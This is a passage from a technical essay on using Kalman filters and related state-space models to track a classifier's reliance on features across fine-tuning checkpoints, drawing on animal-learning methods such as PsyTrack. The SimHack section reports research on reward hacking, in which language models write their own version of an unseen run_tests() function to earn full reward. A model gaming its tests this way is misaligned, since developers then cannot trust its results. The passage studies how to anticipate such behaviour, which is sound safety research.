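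None of the formulas for P, K and C contains a measurement. A developer who has chosen Q and R can therefore calculate the width of every interval before training starts, which helps in deciding how large the probe set should be. However, a very surprising measurement moves the estimate without widening the interval around it.

### Five checkpoints

Suppose a developer measures reliance on the FilmClub tag at five checkpoints and gets 0.10, 0.35, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.70. Let Q = 0.01 and R = 0.04, so each measurement has a standard error of 0.20. This error is very large, about what an unpaired test with a dozen reviews per arm would give, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

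The filter also needs a starting estimate, which here is 0 with a variance of 0.04, as if the same rough test had given 0 before fine-tuning. At the first checkpoint, P = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 and K = 0.05/0.09 = 0.556. The innovation is 0.10, so the new estimate is 0 + 0.556 × 0.10 = 0.056, with a variance of 0.444 × 0.05 = 0.022. At the second checkpoint, P = 0.022 + 0.01 = 0.032, and the remaining steps are the same.

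| Checkpoint | Prediction | Measurement | Innovation | Gain | Estimate | 95% half-width |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.556 | 0.056 | 0.292 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.35 | 0.294 | 0.446 | 0.187 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.187 | 0.15 | −0.037 | 0.410 | 0.172 | 0.251 |
| 4 | 0.172 | 0.60 | 0.428 | 0.398 | 0.342 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.342 | 0.70 | 0.358 | 0.393 | 0.483 | 0.246 |

The half-width is 1.96 times the square root of C. It starts at 0.39, the same as for a single raw measurement, and falls to about 0.25. The estimates are also steadier than the measurements. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the measurement drops by 0.20 but the estimate drops by less than 0.02.

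The raw measurements and the filter's estimates both first show that the classifier relies on the tag at checkpoint 4, even though the estimates have narrower intervals. At checkpoint 2, the measurement is 0.35 ± 0.39 and the estimate is 0.19 ± 0.26, so both intervals include zero. At checkpoint 4, both intervals exclude zero, and the measurement is the stronger evidence, at 3.0 standard errors above zero compared with 2.7 for the estimate. The estimate is less noisy, but the earlier, lower measurements are still pulling it down. By checkpoint 5, the estimate is the stronger evidence, at 3.9 standard errors compared with 3.5.

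### Memory and lag

The gain in the table falls quickly at first and then settles. In the long run P stops changing, and the gain depends only on the ratio q = Q/R, the signal-to-noise ratio:

K = (√(q² + 4q) − q)/2

In the example, q is 0.25 and the gain K settles at 0.39. With 5,000 reviews per arm, R would be about 0.0001 and q would be 100. K would then be 0.99, and the filter would pass each measurement through almost unchanged.

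Once the gain is constant, each estimate is K times the new measurement plus 1 − K times the old estimate. Substituting the formula into itself repeatedly gives:

mₜ = K[yₜ + (1 − K)yₜ₋₁ + (1 − K)²yₜ₋₂ + …]

This is an exponentially weighted average, the smoothing formula that many training dashboards apply to loss curves. In the example, the latest measurement has a weight of 0.39, the one before it 0.24, then 0.15, 0.09 and so on. The filter derives these weights from Q and R and also supplies an interval. It also handles the start of the run, before the gain has settled. At checkpoint 5, the starting guess of zero still has 5% of the weight.

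Averaging old measurements makes the estimate late when reliance keeps moving the same way. Suppose true reliance rises by d at every checkpoint, and let L be the average amount by which the estimate trails it. Just before an update, the gap has grown from L to L + d. The update closes a fraction K of the gap, so in the steady state:

L = (1 − K)(L + d), which gives L = d(1 − K)/K

With K = 0.39, the estimate trails by 1.56d, or 1.56 checkpoints, which is also the average age of the measurements in the weighted average.

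If reliance rises by 0.10 per checkpoint, the estimate is about 0.16 too low. If it rises by 0.20 per checkpoint, the estimate is 0.31 too low, which is more than the interval's half-width of about 0.25, so the interval would miss the true value more often than not. The stated 95% coverage assumes that reliance follows a random walk with variance Q, which would not typically climb this fast and steadily.

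When reliance rises steadily by d per checkpoint, the innovations average d/K instead of zero. For a rise of 0.10 per checkpoint, that average is 0.26, about one standard deviation of a single innovation. A run of positive innovations is therefore a sign that reliance is climbing faster than the model allows, and alarm rules can check for such runs.

A better measurement reduces both the noise and the lag. Four times as many reviews would cut R to 0.01 and raise the long-run gain to 0.62. The half-width would fall from about 0.25 to 0.15, and the lag from 1.6 checkpoints to 0.6. Raising Q would also shorten the lag, but it would let more measurement noise into the estimate.

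### Several features at once

A designed regression measures several reliance coefficients together, and the filter can follow all of them. The scores sₜ that checkpoint t gives to the probe inputs have the same form as in the single-checkpoint regression, but the coefficients now change between checkpoints:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + wₜ  (wₜ has covariance matrix Q)

sₜ = Xβₜ + εₜ  (each error has variance σ²)

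Särkkä, in *From Linear Regression to Kalman Filter and Beyond*, calls this the drift model for linear regression. The prediction step is Pₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + Q again, now with matrices. If β̂ₜ is the ordinary least-squares estimate from checkpoint t alone, the update is:

Cₜ⁻¹ = Pₜ⁻¹ + XᵀX/σ²

mₜ = Cₜ[Pₜ⁻¹mₜ₋₁ + (XᵀX/σ²)β̂ₜ]

The inverse of a covariance matrix measures precision. The first line adds the prediction's precision to the new regression's, and the second averages the two sets of coefficients, weighted by those precisions.

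With a full factorial design and a diagonal starting covariance and Q, the vector filter splits into separate one-feature filters, each with R = σ²/N. But in the original validation set, the tag and the label had a correlation of 0.8, so a sample that happens to overstate reliance on the tag will tend to understate reliance on the opinion, and the vector filter allows for this.

The off-diagonal entries of Q describe how the real changes in different kinds of reliance are correlated. Between checkpoints A and B in the earlier table, reliance on the tag rose while reliance on the opinion fell. A developer who expects this pattern to continue could give the two a negative covariance in Q. Then, if a later test measured only the tag and showed a rise, the filter would also lower its estimate for the opinion. That reduction would come only from the developer's assumption. Since the two kinds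 of reliance can change separately, a diagonal Q is safer until there is evidence that they are linked.

It also has far fewer numbers to set. Estima, the company whose RATS software fits regressions of this kind, lists the parameters of the general version as the starting coefficients, two full covariance matrices and the measurement variance. For ten coefficients, that makes 121 numbers. Estima also warns that a large Q lets the coefficients shift to explain individual data points, and by default it sets Q to a hundred-millionth of the starting covariance. That advice comes from economic forecasting, where each date supplies one new observation per equation. A probe set supplies hundreds or thousands per checkpoint, enough to estimate every coefficient afresh, so there is much less reason to keep Q so small.

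### Revising earlier estimates

The filter's estimate for checkpoint 2 uses only the first two measurements. After the run, the later ones can improve it. If reliance was high at checkpoints 4 and 5, then a gradual random walk was probably already rising at checkpoint 2. A smoother makes this revision by working backwards from the last checkpoint, where the smoothed estimate m̃ equals the filtered one:

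m̃ₜ = mₜ + Gₜ(m̃ₜ₊₁ − mₜ)  Gₜ = Cₜ/(Cₜ + Q)

For checkpoint 4, G = 0.0159/0.0259 = 0.614, and the revised estimate is 0.342 + 0.614 × (0.483 − 0.342) = 0.428. Repeating this calculation for each earlier checkpoint, in reverse order, gives the whole trajectory.

| Checkpoint | Filtered estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.06 ± 0.29 | 0.21 ± 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.19 ± 0.26 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
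| 3 | 0.17 ± 0.25 | 0.33 ± 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 ± 0.25 | 0.43 ± 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.48 ± 0.25 | 0.48 ± 0.25 |

The smoothed interval excludes zero from checkpoint 2 onwards, two checkpoints earlier than the filtered interval. This helps someone work out afterwards which batch of training data introduced the shortcut, but it would not have given an earlier warning. With only the first three measurements, the smoothed estimate for checkpoint 2 is 0.18 ± 0.22, which still includes zero. The fourth measurement changes that, but by then the filtered interval excludes zero too. Smoothing does not change the estimate at the newest checkpoint, which is the one that matters for deciding whether to stop the run.

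Smoothing can also make a change appear to start too early. The five measurements are fairly consistent with a sudden jump between checkpoints 3 and 4, since the first three average 0.20 and the last two average 0.65. A smoother based on small, frequent changes turns such a jump into a gradual rise and raises the estimates before the jump.

### Uneven gaps and forgetting

Developers often save checkpoints at irregular intervals, or find that one is missing. A random walk that continues for three times as long accumulates three times the variance, so the developer can set Q per training step and multiply it by the number of steps since the last measurement. If checkpoint 5 in the example had come after a gap three times the usual length, Q for that gap would be 0.03. The gain would rise from 0.39 to 0.53, and the estimate from 0.48 to 0.53. *Bayesian Filtering and Smoothing* (Särkkä and Svensson,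 2023) has a chapter on converting continuous-time models into discrete steps, which covers more complicated cases.

*Maximum likelihood estimation of time series models* (Proietti and Luati, 2012) handles a missing measurement by skipping the update. The estimate stays the same, and its variance grows by another Q.

The number of training steps may not be the right measure of time, however, because many runs gradually lower the learning rate, which scales the optimiser's adjustments. A thousand late steps may then change the model much less than a thousand early ones, in which case a constant Q per step would be too small at the start and too large at the end. The sum of the learning rates over the steps might be a better measure, but this would need testing on real runs.

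Some practitioners avoid specifying Q at all. The lecture notes *Discounting* describe Q as the hardest quantity to elicit in practice and give a shortcut from the statisticians Mike West and Jeff Harrison, which divides the old variance by a forgetting factor δ between 0 and 1:

Pₜ = Cₜ₋₁/δ, which implies Q = Cₜ₋₁(1 − δ)/δ

The notes give 0.9 to 0.99 as the typical range for δ. For a single coefficient with constant R, the long-run gain is 1 − δ, so the estimate lags a steady rise by δ/(1 − δ) checkpoints, which is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. The usual values therefore suit long series. In a run with 20 checkpoints, they would hide most of the change the developer is looking for. The filter in the example corresponds to δ = 0.61.

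*Kalman Filter for Online Classification* (2023) uses a Kalman filter with a forgetting coefficient to train a linear classifier on top of a neural network, updating the classifier's weights as new data arrive. In the method described here, an ordinary optimiser trains the model and the filter only analyses test results.

### Trends and jumps

If reliance is likely to keep moving in one direction, the model can include a slope gₜ, the expected change per checkpoint:

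bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + gₜ₋₁ + wₜ  gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + zₜ

In the local linear trend model, the filter estimates the slope from the same measurements, since repeated positive innovations imply a positive slope. Its estimates therefore eventually catch up with a steady rise. The variance of the slope noise zₜ controls how quickly the slope can change. Setting that variance to zero gives what Koopman describes as a random walk with constant drift.

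Adding a constant slope to the model, with a starting estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10, changes the estimate at checkpoint 5 from 0.48 ± 0.25 to 0.61 ± 0.29. The new estimate is closer to the last two measurements, but its interval is wider because the filter has to estimate both reliance and its slope from the same five measurements. The estimated slope is 0.10 ± 0.11, so five rough measurements don't establish a trend. As before, the interval for reliance first excludes zero at checkpoint 4. If reliance stopped rising after checkpoint 5, the filter would keep predicting increases for some time.

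The R package *walker* fits regression coefficients that follow either a plain random walk or a smoother one with a changing slope. It also accepts outcomes that aren't normally distributed, such as yes-or-no answers.

A slope doesn't help with sudden changes, but a switching model allows for them by giving Q two possible values, a small one for ordinary checkpoints and a large one for rare jumps. After each measurement, the filter compares how well the two values explain the innovation. Suppose 5% of checkpoints involve a jump, and jumps have a standard deviation of 0.50. The innovation at checkpoint 4 was 0.43, which is 1.4 times as likely under a jump as under ordinary drift. The probability of a jump therefore rises from 5% to only 7%, and the estimate moves from 0.34 to 0.36. With a standard error of 0.20, one high measurement isn't enough to distinguish a jump from measurement error.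 More precise measurements would make the two easier to tell apart.

An exact switching filter also needs much more computation as checkpoints accumulate, because it tracks every possible history of jumps. Each checkpoint may or may not have had a jump, so there are 32 possible histories after five checkpoints and more than 10¹⁵ after fifty. Practical versions merge or drop the unlikely ones.

### Estimating Q and R

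The example took both variances as given. In practice, a developer has to estimate at least one of them, and can distinguish the two because real change and measurement error affect the measurements differently. An error that makes one measurement too high raises the change leading up to it and lowers the change after it, while a real rise carries over into later measurements. In the local level model, the successive differences between measurements therefore have variance Q + 2R, and neighbouring differences have covariance −R.

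In the example, the differences are 0.25, −0.20, 0.45 and 0.10. Their average square is 0.079, and the average product of neighbouring differences is −0.032. That gives R ≈ 0.032 and Q ≈ 0.079 − 2R ≈ 0.015. Both are fairly close to the assumed values, though with only four differences this is partly luck.

Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently. If Q and R are right, the innovations have mean zero and variance Sₜ and are uncorrelated with earlier measurements, as Koopman (2020), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting*, shows. With normal errors they are independent, so the log-likelihood of the whole series is a sum with one term per checkpoint:

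ln L(Q, R) = −½ Σ [ln(2πSₜ) + uₜ²/Sₜ]

The developer runs the filter with many values of Q and R and keeps the pair with the highest total. If Q is too small, the squared innovations are large compared with their predicted variances, and the second term grows. If Q is too large, the predicted variances are too large and the first term grows. With good values, uₜ²/Sₜ averages about 1. For the five checkpoints, the average is 1.2 at Q = 0.01 and 2.0 at Q = 0, which treats reliance as constant.

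With R fixed at 0.04, the likelihood is highest at a Q of about 0.03. Using that value would raise the estimate at checkpoint 5 from 0.48 to 0.58. But the likelihood at a Q of 0.01 is still about two-thirds of the maximum, so five checkpoints are too few to choose confidently between the two values.

Fixing R is often reasonable here because a probe set gives a standard error for every measurement, and R is the square of that error. Most uses of the filter lack this advantage. An economist, for example, can't measure last year's inflation again to see how noisy the figure was. However, when checkpoints receive the same reviews, they share some sampling error, which acts as a constant bias. R should include only the part of the error that varies between checkpoints, or the gain will be too low. If reliance itself jumps from one checkpoint to the next and immediately returns, the state-space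 model treats those movements as measurement noise, and the maximum-likelihood R will exceed the sampling variance. A developer interested in lasting drift may want this treatment, and the larger R doesn't mean the test is faulty.

The starting value also affects the estimate of Q. Proietti and Luati recommend a version of the likelihood that treats the starting level as completely unknown, particularly for short series in which the real changes are small compared with the noise. In one simulated series of 100 points, with ten deleted, this version estimated the signal-to-noise ratio more accurately than the version that fits the starting level as an extra parameter. They also warn that likelihood-ratio statistics don't follow their usual distribution in tests of whether a component changes at all. Developers therefore can't use the standard critical values to test Q = 0, which would mean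 that reliance stayed constant throughout the run.

Even after a careful fit, the filter's intervals are too narrow, because the usual variance formulas treat the estimated parameters as if they were known exactly, according to the manual for the econometrics program EViews. In the example, the filter gives 0.48 ± 0.25 for checkpoint 5 if Q is 0.01 and 0.58 ± 0.30 if Q is 0.03, and neither interval accounts for the uncertainty about which Q is right.

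## Has changing behaviour been tracked this way before?

No published study appears to have used a Kalman filter, or any other regression with changing coefficients, to track a model's reliance on features across fine-tuning checkpoints. Recent papers apply such filters to neural networks for other purposes. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) freezes a pretrained model and uses the filter to adjust a small set of added parameters as labelled examples arrive. *Bayesian Natural Gradient Fine-Tuning of CLIP Models via Kalman Filtering* (2025) uses the filter as the optimiser. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) runs a two-state filter within a single piece of reasoning to estimate at each step whether it is still reliable.

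*Signal and Noise* (2025) comes closer because it smooths measurements across checkpoints, though it measures overall skill rather than reliance on features. It predicts which of two partly trained models will rank higher at the end of training, using either their latest benchmark scores or an exponential moving average of their scores so far. The average predicted better at almost every training step. A Kalman filter for the local level model computes the same kind of average once its gain has settled, so this is some evidence that filtering checkpoint measurements helps.

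The nearest match in method comes from neuroscience, where the learners are rats and mice.

### PsyTrack

You can't tell from an animal's accuracy, or a model's, what it is responding to. *Efficient inference for time-varying behavior during learning* (Roy, Bak and colleagues, 2018) introduced PsyTrack, a program that uses an animal's choices to estimate how strongly each feature influences the animal on each trial. *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments* (Roy, Bak and colleagues, 2020) tested PsyTrack further and applied it to mice.

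In one of their tasks, a rat hears tone A and then, after a delay, tone B. It earns a reward by going right if A was louder and left if B was louder. The two tones are the core features. The rat may also respond to features that can't help it, such as the side it chose on the previous trial. If xₜ lists the features on trial t and βₜ lists their reliance coefficients, PsyTrack assumes:

P(right on trial t) = 1/(1 + e^(−xₜ·βₜ))

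βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + wₜ  (the change in coefficient k has variance σₖ²)

The first equation is a logistic regression, which suits a choice between two options. The second is a random walk with a diagonal Q. Each trial supplies only one choice but has several unknown coefficients, so they can't be estimated from that trial alone. The random walk solves this problem by using information from nearby trials.

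Each feature has its own volatility σₖ, the typical change in its coefficient from one trial to the next. This lets a side preference fluctuate quickly while reliance on a tone builds slowly. Each feature also has a second volatility, σ_day, for the change between the last trial of one session and the first trial of the next, since overnight an animal may forget or consolidate what it learned. If both volatilities are close to zero, PsyTrack reduces to an ordinary regression with constant coefficients. If σₖ is close to zero and σ_day is very large, the result is a separate regression for every session.

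For given volatilities, PsyTrack finds the whole trajectory at once by maximising:

Σ ln P(choice on trial t) − ½ Σ (change in coefficient k)²/σₖ²

The first sum, over trials, rewards trajectories that explain the choices. The second, over trials and features, penalises changes from one trial to the next, with σ_day replacing σₖ at session boundaries.

PsyTrack then chooses the volatilities by evidence maximisation, which works like the maximum-likelihood choice of Q. It finds the volatilities that make the observed choices most probable, averaged over all the trajectories the random walk could produce. This average can't be computed exactly for binary choices, so PsyTrack approximates the distribution of trajectories with a normal distribution centred on the most probable one. A further approximation avoids refitting the whole trajectory for every candidate set of volatilities.

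Roy and colleagues first tried PsyTrack on simulated choices, for which they knew the true coefficients. In the 2018 paper, they generated four random walks over 64,000 trials and drew 20 sets of choices from them. The estimates followed the true coefficients closely in every set, and in further simulations the estimated volatilities approached the true ones as the number of trials grew. In the 2020 paper, they simulated ten sessions of 500 trials. One coefficient changed only within sessions, another only between them, and a third did both. PsyTrack estimated a within-session and a between-session volatility for each coefficient, six in total. It recovered the four real volatilities and estimated low values for the other two.

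These simulations used the same random walk that PsyTrack assumes. They show that the fitting works when the assumption is right, but not that real learners change in this way.

### What the animals relied on

Roy and colleagues followed one rat through its first 20,000 trials. At the start, its coefficients for both tones were near zero. It tended to repeat its previous choice, to go to the side that had been correct last time, and to favour the left. Its reliance on tone B began to grow very early, but reliance on tone A stayed near zero for many thousands of trials. Eventually the tone coefficients became equal in size and opposite in sign, as the task requires, while the history coefficients shrank. Tone B was probably easier to learn because the rat made its choice right after hearing it. Across the larger group of 19 rats, reliance on tone B also developed before reliance on tone A.

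The raw choices support this account. Roy and colleagues looked at trials from early in one rat's training where right was correct and the rat had correctly gone left on the trial before. The rat went right on only 16% of them.

They also refitted the model without the three history features. On held-out trials, the share of choices it predicted correctly fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. The estimates for the two tones and the side preference hardly changed, so a reader could not have detected the omission from those three curves. A developer who leaves the FilmClub tag out of a regression could likewise get plausible trajectories for every other feature.

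One mouse had to turn a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or the right of a screen. For nine sessions its accuracy stayed at chance, but its coefficients for the left and right patterns rose and fell together, which meant that its preference for one side was shifting. The coefficients began to separate in the tenth session, and by the sixteenth the mouse was about 80% accurate on the easier patterns. People who did the tone task after hearing the rules had nearly constant coefficients, which is evidence that PsyTrack doesn't produce drift where there is little or none.

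PsyTrack handles sudden changes less well. It smooths a jump in the middle of a session into an S-shaped curve, which is shallower when the volatility is lower. Part of the rise then appears before the jump, as with a Kalman smoother. In a later stage of the mouse task, the side where most patterns appeared switched from time to time, and the mouse's estimated side preference sometimes seemed to change before the switch. Roy and colleagues attribute this mostly to the smoothing.

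### From sessions to checkpoints

PsyTrack's model carries over to a fine-tuning run with few changes:

| PsyTrack | Fine-tuning run |
|---|---|
| Trial | One input from the probe set |
| Session | Checkpoint |
| Choice of left or right | The model's answer, or its logit |
| Volatility within a session, σ | Zero |
| Volatility between sessions, σ_day | Square root of the process noise Q |

A checkpoint is frozen, so its coefficients are the same for every probe input, and all the change belongs to the between-session term. PsyTrack's ability to track change within a session, one of its main attractions, is therefore of no use here. Calvano, Mohr and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*, fitted a dynamic regression of this type to 94,871 choices by 20 gerbils. Its estimates closely matched those from separate regressions for each session, and its advantage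 was that it also showed changes within sessions. The sessions averaged about 211 trials, far fewer than the number of inputs a developer can give to a checkpoint.

A checkpoint is easier to study in other respects. A developer can ask it 5,000 questions without changing it, whereas a rat may learn from each trial and change its behaviour. A developer can also add or remove a tag at will to test its effect. Experimenters can't assign a rat's previous choice at random, so the coefficient on that choice describes an association.

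The small number of checkpoints makes σ_day harder to estimate precisely. A run with 20 checkpoints provides only 19 changes between consecutive checkpoints. Even if a developer knew every coefficient exactly and the changes were normally distributed, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1/√(2 × 19), or 16% of its value. With ten checkpoints, the standard error would be about 24%. Measurement error would increase both figures.

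PsyTrack's coefficients are also on a different scale from differences in probability. They measure changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. For the two review classifiers in the earlier table, with each feature coded as 1 or 0, the tag's coefficient rises from 0 at checkpoint A to 5.4 at checkpoint B, and the opinion's falls from 4.4 to 2.4. In probabilities, reliance on the opinion falls much further, from 80 percentage points to 16, because the tag pushes many of B's answers close to 0% or 100%, where the same change in log-odds moves the probability less. A developer should choose the scale before the run, since an alarm set to go off when reliance on the opinion halves would go off here if reliance were measured in probability, but not if it were measured in log-odds.

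### Adding a learning rule

A random walk doesn't predict which way reliance will move. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, added a prediction to PsyTrack's second equation:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + vₜ + wₜ

Here vₜ is the change that a learning rule predicts from the latest trial, and wₜ is the random remainder. They tested several rules on 78,000 choices by 13 mice. The simplest was REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning rule that makes a rewarded choice more likely. On average, 30% of the estimated change in the mice's coefficients, measured by squared size, was in the direction this rule predicted. The figure was 92% for a version that subtracts an adjustable baseline from the reward, so mistakes can also change the coefficients.

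The 92% is weaker evidence for the second rule than it seems. The estimated trajectory depends partly on the rule used to fit it, and the second rule has more adjustable parameters. In a simulation where the assumed rule was exactly right, the share was only 53%, so a high share doesn't identify the correct rule. Ashwood and colleagues also compared the rules using a score that penalises extra parameters. The baseline version scored best for more mice than any rival, but the best rule varied between animals. They warn that the split between learning and noise depends crucially on choosing the right rule.

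Developers know the rule that changes their network's weights, because they chose the optimiser, but not how each update will alter the network's reliance on a given feature. If they could predict part of that change, the filter would lag less. When reliance rises by d per checkpoint and the state-space model predicts a rise of v, the long-run lag falls from d(1 − K)/K to (d − v)(1 − K)/K. In the earlier example, with a rise of 0.10 per checkpoint and a gain of 0.39, a prediction of 0.08 would cut the lag from 0.16 to 0.03. A wrong prediction could increase the lag.

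Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, inferred the learning rule from data instead of choosing it in advance. They trained a neural network on one group of mice to predict how the coefficients change after each trial, given the current coefficients, the stimulus, the choice and the reward. They then applied it to the stimuli and choices of mice it hadn't seen. It predicted their choices better than REINFORCE did, and its trajectories agreed closely with PsyTrack's. A version with a memory of earlier trials did better still, and it made larger updates after a series of rewarded trials. Liu and colleagues caution that different learned rules can fit the same choices about equally well.

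### SimHack

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) also learned a transition from some runs and applied it to others, but their learners were language models. They studied reward hacking in reinforcement learning on coding problems. In their main setup, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could earn full reward by writing its own version that was easy to pass.

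For each training problem, SimHack keeps three probabilities: that the model's answer will be correct, a hack, or neither. It simulates a training step by drawing answers from these probabilities and then using the results to update them. Let Δ be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of hacking on one problem. Without a smoothing term that SimHack adds, the update is:

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + ηₜ(aₜΔₜ + cₜ)

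The factor ηₜ follows the learning rate. The terms aₜ and cₜ depend on the sampled answers, with each answer weighted by how its reward compared with the average for its problem. The term aₜ amplifies or dampens shifts that have already happened, while cₜ lets a successful hack on one problem increase hacking on others, even those where the model hasn't yet hacked.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to only ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger one. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. The test covered eight training recipes, with ten real runs of each. The recipes differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of answers per problem.

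For comparison, they repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average, while SimHack's were off by 11.3%. SimHack also ranked the recipes by onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 versus 0.67.

Chance differences between runs limit how well any method can do on this test. With means instead of medians, the mean of all ten runs would lie exactly halfway between the means of the two halves, so its error would be half the comparison method's, or about 11.8% here. SimHack's error is already about that small, so this test would have difficulty showing whether a better simulator exists.

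Two details make the result less impressive. Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, probably because most runs never reached 50% hacking. The researchers recorded the last step as the onset for such runs. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack was also barely better than five real runs at predicting the 20th percentile of onset, the step by which a fifth of runs have begun to hack. Its average loss was 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the real runs, though early onsets are the ones a developer most needs to anticipate.

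The predictions were still good enough to help choose the order of the training problems. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with four orderings chosen using SimHack than with four standard orderings. All of these runs used the same problem pool and model family, so the results don't show whether a fitted simulator would work on a different task.

SimHack tracks how often a model produces labelled behaviours, so it measures expression rather than reliance. The researchers didn't edit features of the prompts to see whether the answers changed. The share of hacks could rise because the model responds to the mention of run_tests(), or because it writes its own tests whatever the prompt contains. A developer could tell these apart by deleting that mention from a copy of each prompt and tracking the difference between the two hacking rates across checkpoints. SimHack's transition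 might describe both rates, though this would need testing.

SimHack receives no measurements from the run it predicts once training begins, so it also isn't a filter. In Kalman's terms, it has a detailed prediction step but no update step. PsyTrack's prediction step carries little information, and its estimates come mostly from the animal's choices. A tracker could combine a learned transition with measurements at each checkpoint, which would correct the prediction when a run departs from it.

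### Hidden states in training runs

PsyTrack and SimHack both track quantities that change gradually. A hidden Markov model assumes that the learner is always in one of several distinct states, and estimates that state from noisy measurements. Such a model suits abrupt changes, which may be common early in learning. Bruijns and Dayan (2021) fitted mouse choices with a model that allowed both new behaviours and gradual changes to existing ones. The mice learned mainly through drastic changes at first and through adjustments later.

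In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied a hidden Markov model to neural networks in training. On each of several tasks, they trained a network 40 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics, such as the overall size and spread of the network's weights. The hidden Markov model assigned each checkpoint to a state, which produced a map of the routes that training took.

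The routes that runs took through training depended on the training setup as well as the task. On a small arithmetic task, the runs took several routes, and some learned to generalise thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. Adding a stabilising component and using smaller batches put all the runs on one route and made learning about 30 times faster. On ordinary image classification, all 40 runs took the same route. When the researchers removed two components that stabilise the image network, the runs split between a fast route and a slow one. Runs on the fast route reached the target accuracy after about 3,500 steps on average, and those on the slow route after about 7,300.

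The share of checkpoints that a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variance in convergence time on the arithmetic task, but only 9% on ordinary image classification. Hu and colleagues point out that the shares come from the whole run, so this isn't a forecast. The shares may also partly reflect convergence time itself, because a run that converges late has to spend longer in the states that come before convergence.

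van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended the method to 50 language-model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, went wrong, with sudden jumps in the training loss. Their routes departed from the others long before their benchmark scores fell. A hidden Markov model fitted to a model less than a tenth as large also picked out the two bad runs.

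Those results used the complete runs, which limits their use as an early warning. When van der Wal and colleagues used only the first part of each run, they couldn't reliably predict final performance until at least step 120,000 of 143,000, or 84% of the way through. There were also only two failures, so it isn't clear how often a run that takes an unusual route fails.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) fits a hidden Markov model to the weights of models trained on successive periods of data. The states it recovers follow the mix of class labels more closely than they follow the geometry of the weights, so they mostly describe how the data changed.

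None of these hidden Markov models identifies the features a network relies on. The overall size of the weights, for example, doesn't show whether a review classifier uses the opinion or the tag. Fitting a hidden Markov model to reliance coefficients instead of weight statistics might give states that correspond to "mostly opinion" and "mostly tag". The model would then represent a jump between them without smoothing it into a gradual change.

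### Variation between repeated runs

One run's trajectory may be a poor guide to the next, even with the same recipe. One of SimHack's recipes put the most hackable problems last. Across ten runs of it, the median onset of five runs differed from that of the other five by 45% on average. In the runs van der Wal and colleagues studied, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in every run of the 160-million-parameter model, but at step 18,000 ± 22,600 for the 410-million-parameter model, even without the two failed runs.

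Averaging repeated runs before fitting a filter would hide this variation and distort the estimates. Suppose that in each run reliance on the tag jumps from 0 to 0.8 at a random step, uniformly distributed between 1,000 and 3,000. The average over many runs then rises by 0.04 every 100 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the mean squared change over this period is 0.0016 for the average and 0.032 for a single run. A developer who set Q from the average would make it 20 times too small, and the filter would respond much too slowly to the jump in a new run. Roy and colleagues found the same contrast in mice, whose average coefficients separated smoothly while those of individual animals followed very different paths.

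It is therefore better to fit each run separately and use earlier runs to estimate how large and frequent the changes tend to be. Differences between runs can also come from the measurements. Van der Wal and colleagues measured gender bias at many checkpoints and found a sudden shift towards male words between steps 100 and 1,000. The bias scores varied widely across seeds, and they suspect this reflects unreliable benchmarks more than real differences between the models. A filter can help check this suspicion if the developer has an independent estimate of the measurement error.

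## Is a filter needed when every checkpoint can be tested again?

PsyTrack needs its filter-like smoothing because a rat makes each choice only once, whereas a developer can test a checkpoint on 5,000 reviews almost as easily as on 50. For a small classifier, a filter is therefore mostly unnecessary, because testing on enough inputs can make the error of every measurement negligible.

Suppose that real changes in reliance have a standard deviation of 0.02 per checkpoint, so Q = 0.0004. With the earlier unpaired standard error, √(0.5/n), and the long-run gain K, the filtered error is √(KR):

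| Inputs per arm | Error of one measurement | Gain | Error after filtering | Unfiltered inputs per arm for the same error | Lag in checkpoints |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0.100 | 0.18 | 0.043 | 276 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.46 | 0.022 | 1,079 | 1.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.83 | 0.009 | 6,036 | 0.2 |

The filter removes more than half of the error when each arm has 50 inputs, but only 9% when each has 5,000. It also makes the estimate lag behind changes in reliance, and the lag is longer for the smaller test. If reliance rose steadily by 0.02 per checkpoint, the estimate from 50 inputs would trail by 0.09, about twice its stated error, while the estimate from 5,000 would trail by 0.004. The filter helps even less with matched pairs. In the earlier example, it would cut the error from 0.051 to 0.029 with 50 pairs, and from 0.0051 to 0.0049 with 5,000.

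Here, a test with 1,250 inputs per arm has an error equal to the typical real change. At that size, the filter cuts the error by about a fifth, and it cuts less for any larger test. *A guide to state-space modeling of ecological time series* (2020) reports a similar pattern from fisheries research, where state-space models had the clearest advantage when process noise and measurement noise were both large. Simpler models did well enough when one of the two was small, provided the analyst knew which one.

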